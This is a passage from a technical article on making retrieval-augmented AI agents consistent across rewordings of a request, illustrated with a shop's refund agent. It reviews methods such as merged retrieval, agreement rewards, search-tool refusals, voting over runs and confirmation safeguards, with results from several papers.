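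| Collection | BGE alone: lost | BGE alone: net gain | Merged: lost | Merged: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97 | 1,177 | 23 | 873 |
| HotpotQA | 143 | 604 | 24 | 677 |
| FiQA (finance) | 28 | 156 | 6 | 137 |

Merging prevented most of the losses in every case. It served more queries overall than BGE alone on HotpotQA, but 304 fewer on Natural Questions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar drop on a million passages, where nDCG@10 was 0.736 for embedding search, 0.680 for the hybrid and 0.409 for BM25.

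Giving the model both complete lists avoids the trade-off because it keeps all the old successes, but the model may have to read twenty passages instead of ten.

A lost passage does not always change the answer. A small language model went from a right answer to a wrong one on 24 of the 143 HotpotQA queries that BGE lost. It had already answered the other 119 wrongly with BM25's passages.

### Training the retriever on rewordings

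Engineers can also train an embedding model to place different wordings of a query closer together. They pair each query with a paraphrase or a misspelled copy, and penalise the model when the two produce different document scores. In terms of the margin condition, this training reduces how far a rewording moves the query.

Both queries in a training pair have to express the same need. If the pairs include bad paraphrases, the model learns to ignore distinctions that matter, such as the one between a damaged item and an unwanted one. Retraining the model also usually requires re-embedding the whole corpus, which can disturb results more than the rewordings did. Training only the part that embeds queries avoids this.

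Such training is still needed with embedding search, which is not robust enough on its own. Jang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with Contriever, an embedding retriever, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell from 27.6% with the original questions to 17.6% with misspellings and 14.5% with human rewrites. The language model also read the altered questions, so the retriever may not have caused the whole drop.

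There is little direct evidence on how much robust training helps current agents. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests newer retrievers with the kinds of rewording that Penha and colleagues used, and reports how far nDCG@10 drops. This measures whether quality holds up on average, so a retriever could do well and still return different documents for each wording.

### Reporting stability beside relevance

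Several of these remedies can make a search steadier but worse. Suppose a page reaches the merged top five only if at least two of three wordings find it, and each wording finds it independently with the same probability.

| One wording finds the page | Merged list contains it | Two single searches disagree | Two merged searches disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 42% | 34% |
| 30% | 22% | 42% | 34% |

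Merging reduces disagreement by the same amount in both rows, so a measure of stability alone would show the same improvement, even though more customers get the page in the first row and fewer do in the second.

The shop can avoid this mistake by recording whether the page needed to decide a refund appears for every wording of a request, only some, or none. If the counts for 100 requests went from 60, 25 and 15 before a change to 68, 8 and 24 after it, the number of requests with a consistent result would rise from 75 to 92. But the number for which no wording finds the page would also rise, from 15 to 24.

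## Making the agent less sensitive to what it retrieves

No search finds the right page for every wording of a request, so engineers can also change the agent so that it detects poor results, gives the same answer even when it retrieves different documents, or checks a decision before acting on it.

### Checking each search against a goal

RE-Searcher, the agent that Fu and colleagues trained, has to state what each search should find. It works in a loop:

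1. The agent writes a goal and a query to match.
2. The search engine returns its results.
3. The agent judges whether the results meet the goal.
4. If they don't, it rewrites the query and searches again for the same goal. If they do, it sets another goal or, once it has all it needs, answers.

In one run, the search engine returned a novel with the same title as the work in question. The agent judged that the results did not meet the goal, changed one keyword and found the right information.

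The model first learned the format from about 1,000 example runs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, as well as judgements in step 3 that GPT-4o-mini assessed as correct. Without the second reward, the agent's judgements were little better than guessing.

Across seven question-answering datasets, the 7-billion-parameter version matched the reference answer exactly on an average of 44.9% of questions, compared with 43.1% for the best competing method using a model of the same size. The 3-billion version scored 40.5%, compared with 39.1%. Fu and colleagues claim the best result on Natural Questions, but Search-R1 scored higher in their own results, 48.0% to 45.3%. The reward for judgements added about 6 points on the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 0.8 points on average.

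The gain in stability is clearer. Across two runs, the larger version answered 8.7% of questions correctly in one run but not the other, compared with about 17% for the same model trained only on the example runs. When the researchers changed a word in the first query, the share of correct answers that became wrong was about 8.6 percentage points lower than for Search-R1.

The loop helps only if the agent sets a good goal. In the lamp case, the second customer's search finds a clear rule on returning sale items. If the goal was to find the refund rule for sale items, the results meet it and the agent stops. If the goal was to find the rule for damaged items bought in a sale, they don't, and the agent searches again.

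### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

Con-RAG, the method from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* for training models to answer paraphrases consistently, leaves the retriever alone, so it also suits a company that uses somebody else's search service. For each training question:

1. Another model writes six paraphrases.
2. The retriever finds passages for each paraphrase separately.
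3. The model writes four answers to each paraphrase, 24 in total.
4. Each answer earns a reward for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases.
5. Training makes the answers that beat the average for their paraphrase more likely, and the others less likely.

With n paraphrases and g answers to each, the reward for answer j to paraphrase i is

rᵢⱼ = 1 / [(n − 1) · g] · Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ)

The sum runs over every answer oᵤₘ to the other paraphrases. The similarity, sim, is a BLEU score, which counts shared words and short phrases. The full formula requires comparing each answer with 20 others, so the researchers saved computation by comparing it with three chosen at random.

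For datasets with short answers, they added an equally weighted reward for matching the correct answer. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, which have long answers, they rewarded only agreement. They also penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it could earn the reward by giving the same empty answer every time.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. Accuracy is the share of exact matches for the first four datasets and a language model's judgement for the last two.

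| Dataset | Accuracy | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% → 77% | 77.8% → 91.3% | 88.5% → 93.0% |
| HotpotQA | 37% → 45% | 62.5% → 73.6% | 71.9% → 88.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28% → 39% | 65.5% → 77.8% | 76.4% → 95.5% |
| MuSiQue | 8% → 23% | 48.2% → 72.3% | 69.7% → 92.7% |
| ELI5 | 74% → 78% | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74.2% → 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 61% → 59% | 53.2% → 59.3% | 68.2% → 75.5% |

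Agreement rose on every dataset, and accuracy fell only on Natural Questions. The model also learned from correct answers, so the first four results don't isolate the effect of rewarding agreement. In a test on TriviaQA that separated the two, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 42% to 51.5% with the agreement reward alone, to 54% with correct answers alone, and to 60% with both. Hamman and colleagues suggest that agreement helps because a correct answer tends to recur across paraphrases, while invented ones vary.

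The model still depends heavily on which passages it receives. On Natural Questions, giving every paraphrase the same passages raised agreement by 15.0 points before training and by 16.2 points after it. This gain also grew after training on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it almost disappeared on TriviaQA. Much of the improvement from training therefore came from making the model less sensitive to the wording of the question. The tests used one search per question, so they don't show how the method would affect an agent that searches repeatedly.

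### Can rewarding agreement entrench an error?

Suppose 60% of a model's answers wrongly refuse a refund and 40% approve it. If an answer earns 1 point when it matches another randomly chosen answer and 0 otherwise, refusals average 0.6 points and approvals 0.4. Training on this reward makes refusals more common, which raises their reward further. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop in models that train on their own majority answer. If approvals had started at 60%, the same process would have removed the error.

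*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) found such entrenchment in a model trained on its own majority answers to questions about charts. Training reinforced the wrong answer on chart types where the majority had already been wrong, notably scatter plots, though the size of the effect varied.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested several such methods on maths and science questions without retrieval. The closest to Con-RAG is Co-Reward, which rewards agreement across different versions of a question. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, Co-Reward raised accuracy in 22 and lowered it in 5, and training collapsed in the other 3. In the worst run that finished, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.8%. A fall that steep suggests that the model broke down more generally, rather than just settling on its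 old majority answers.

Label errors may do little harm if they are random. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of training intact, while flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. The dangerous errors for the shop are therefore those with a common cause, such as a tendency to assume that clearance stock is never refundable.

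Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative, but they argue that consistent errors are still better than inconsistent ones. This is doubtful for refunds, because repeated tests can expose an agent that sometimes approves a valid request and sometimes refuses it, but if the agent always refuses, only a comparison with the correct decision will reveal the error.

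### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do if the tool returns a refusal instead. They ran 557 questions against 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the full collection and once with the passages containing the answer removed. They did not retrain the agents or warn them that the tool might refuse.

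The basic refusal stated that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. A longer version also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". The table shows how often agents declined to answer the unanswerable questions, averaged over two datasets. For the last column, the tool returned passages as usual, but the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) told the agent to answer "unknown" if the passages contained no supporting evidence.

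| Agent | Ordinary passages | Basic refusal | Refusal with suggestion | Instruction in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 23% | 97% | 98% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | – |

For the Qwen models and Haiku together, the basic refusal cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Showing the irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning had little effect, which suggests that the agents relied on whatever text they could see.

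Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. After a refusal, they were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic scoring counted some correct answers as wrong. Memory can supply facts found in Wikipedia, but not the shop's own exception for damaged clearance stock. In 72% of Search-R1's wrong runs after refusals, by contrast, the reasoning included findings that no search had returned.

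These refusals came from an ideal detector, which was told that the researchers had removed the answer. A real tool has to infer this from the search results. The next table compares several detectors using Qwen3 8B, again averaged over the two datasets. The second and third columns show the share of questions on which the tool refused at least once.

| Detector | Refused, unanswerable | Refused, answerable | Agent declines unanswerable questions |
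|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Statistics of BM25 scores | 27% | 6% | 26% |
| Reranker, strict limit on false refusals | 33% | 5% | 31% |
| Reranker, looser limit | 54% | 10% | 45% |
| Language model judging each passage | 66% | 31% | 55% |
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 94% |

Realistic detectors fall short because a failed search can look much like a successful one. Retrieval scores measure how well a passage matches the query, and a passage about the right person or place can match closely without containing the answer. A stricter detector catches more failures but also rejects more useful results. The language model judge's false refusals lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on answerable questions by about one point, but they lowered Haiku's accuracy on one dataset from 54% to 45%.

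A detector that checks one query at a time also can't match the ideal detector. Some of the agent's queries would have missed the answer even in the full collection, so removing the answer didn't change their results. When the tool refused only the queries whose results the removal had changed, Qwen3 8B declined 75% of the unanswerable questions instead of 94%.

If a page exists but the ranking missed it, the agent should search again before it gives up. On HotpotQA, the basic refusal raised Qwen3 8B's average number of searches from 1.4 to 4.1, but the refusal that also suggested "unknown" raised it only to 1.7. The wording that produced the most abstention may therefore be the worse choice for a shop whose missing page is still in the index. Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers completely, so their test doesn't show whether the extra searches would have found such a page.

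### Fixing the search plan

Another way to reduce variation is to take some search decisions away from the model. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, making the plan a deterministic function of the query, so that the same query always leads to the same searches.

Their figures for the Adobe agent set a rough limit on the benefit. About 24% of answer pairs differed, and in 20.1% of those pairs, the runs first differed in the number of opening searches. If fixing that number made all of these pairs agree, the share that differed would fall to about 19%. Fixing every search decision could lower it to about 14%. The true gains would probably be smaller, because runs that start with the same searches can still diverge later.

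A fixed plan can also make the agent miss the right page every time it gets the same question. Suppose the agent's searches explain all the variation in whether it finds the right page, and engineers keep one randomly chosen plan for each question. The share of questions where the agent finds the page in every run would rise from 50.9% to about 61.5%, but the share where it finds the page in at least one run would fall from 69.4% to about 61.5%. On average, the agent would find the page no more often than before.

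Flexibility has some value too. Gupta and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system that searched once, and each found the right page in about 62% of runs. A language model judged the agent's answers much more comprehensive (97.0% against 74.4%), but a smaller share of their claims had support in the retrieved documents (82.9% against 95.7%).

A plan that depends on the exact wording of a request can still change when a customer rewords it. The shop could reduce this risk by sorting requests into a few types, such as damaged goods or late delivery, and giving each type a fixed set of opening searches. Every damage complaint would then trigger a search for the damage rule, whatever else the agent searched for. The classifier could still put two wordings of the same complaint into different types, so the shop would have to test it with paraphrases.

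### Voting over several runs

An agent can also run the same request several times and take the most common answer. For a yes-or-no decision with independent runs, the chance that the majority is right depends on how often a single run is right.

| One run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

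Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in such a vote. The sampled majority may differ from the model's usual answer, or the usual answer may itself be wrong. If a single run is right with probability ρ, the chance of the first error in m runs is at most

exp[−2m · (ρ − ½)²]

This chance shrinks quickly as m grows, but more runs can't correct a usual answer that is wrong.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) ran five search agents eight times per question on four benchmarks. Majority voting raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of agent and benchmark, by 0.7 to 17.8 percentage points, with an average of 6.7. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports smaller gains for stronger agents, whose answers already vary less. Mehta's agents also gained little from voting, because they tended to repeat their mistakes.

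A correct answer can also lose the vote. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, one agent was right in only one or two of its eight runs on 122 questions. To help such answers win, Kook and colleagues weight each vote by

w = max over d of |T(P) ∩ T(d)| / |T(P)|

T(P) is the set of words in the answer, and T(d) is the set of words in a retrieved document d. The weight is therefore the largest share of the answer's words that appear in any one document. Across all 830 questions, accuracy rose from 62.0% with a simple majority to 71.1%.

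The method chose a wrong answer on 26 of the 616 questions that at least one run had answered correctly. In 24 of these, the run it chose had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion. The same could happen in the lamp case, where a refusal that quotes the rule on sale items would score highly.

Rerunning the agent on the same customer message may not help if the message's wording makes the search miss the page with the relevant rule. Running the agent on several paraphrases gives it more chances to find that page, but the runs are still not fully independent. *Argus* (2026) finds that the gains from parallel runs level off because their evidence overlaps.

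Eight runs would cost about eight times as much as one. In *W&D* (2026), a research agent that made one tool call at a time cost $102.50 per 100 difficult web questions, and one that made three calls at once cost $65.70. At those prices, eight runs would cost about $8.20 or $5.30 per question. A refund request should need far less searching, so each run should cost less.

Voting on actions can lower an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent proposed several next actions and took the most common one. On one benchmark, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. A refund agent should therefore compare the amount and recipient of each proposed refund, not the wording. Each run should also only propose a refund, so that eight runs can't issue eight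 payments.

### Safeguards for consequential actions

The safeguards below rest on engineering judgement, not on the experiments above.

**Software can fetch binding rules by identifier instead of searching for them.** The shop can give each refund rule a permanent identifier and list which rules apply to each kind of case. When a customer reports damage to an item bought in a sale, software reads the order record and adds both the damage rule and the sale rule to the agent's context. Neither rule depends on a search ranking, so new pages or a rebuilt index can't cause it to be left out. Search remains useful for background and unusual questions.

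This works only if the software classifies the case correctly and somebody keeps the list up to date. Each rule also needs a start date, an end date and a note saying which rule applies when two conflict. The agent can still misread a rule, as the τ-Knowledge agents did even when they had every necessary document.

Before issuing a refund, the agent should cite the rule that allows it and the facts that satisfy that rule. Software can then check that the rule is current, that the customer reported the damage within 30 days, and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. A person or a separate model may need to judge conditions that require interpretation, such as whether a photograph shows damage.

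Refusals need a check too. In the lamp case, the rule on sale items supports the refusal if the agent overlooks the exception, so the software should also confirm that the agent has considered every rule listed for that kind of case, including those it did not cite.

**The agent should ask for confirmation before irreversible steps.** The person who confirms a payment or deletion should see the exact action, the amount, the recipient and the rule it is based on. Asking every time would slow the service and might lead staff to approve without reading, so the shop could reserve confirmation for large refunds, new recipients and cases in which repeated runs disagree. The software should also give each refund a unique reference, so that a repeated tool call can't pay the customer twice.

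Confirming payments would not have helped the second lamp customer, because the agent never proposed a payment. A wrongful refusal needs a different safeguard, such as an easy way for the customer to have a person review the decision.
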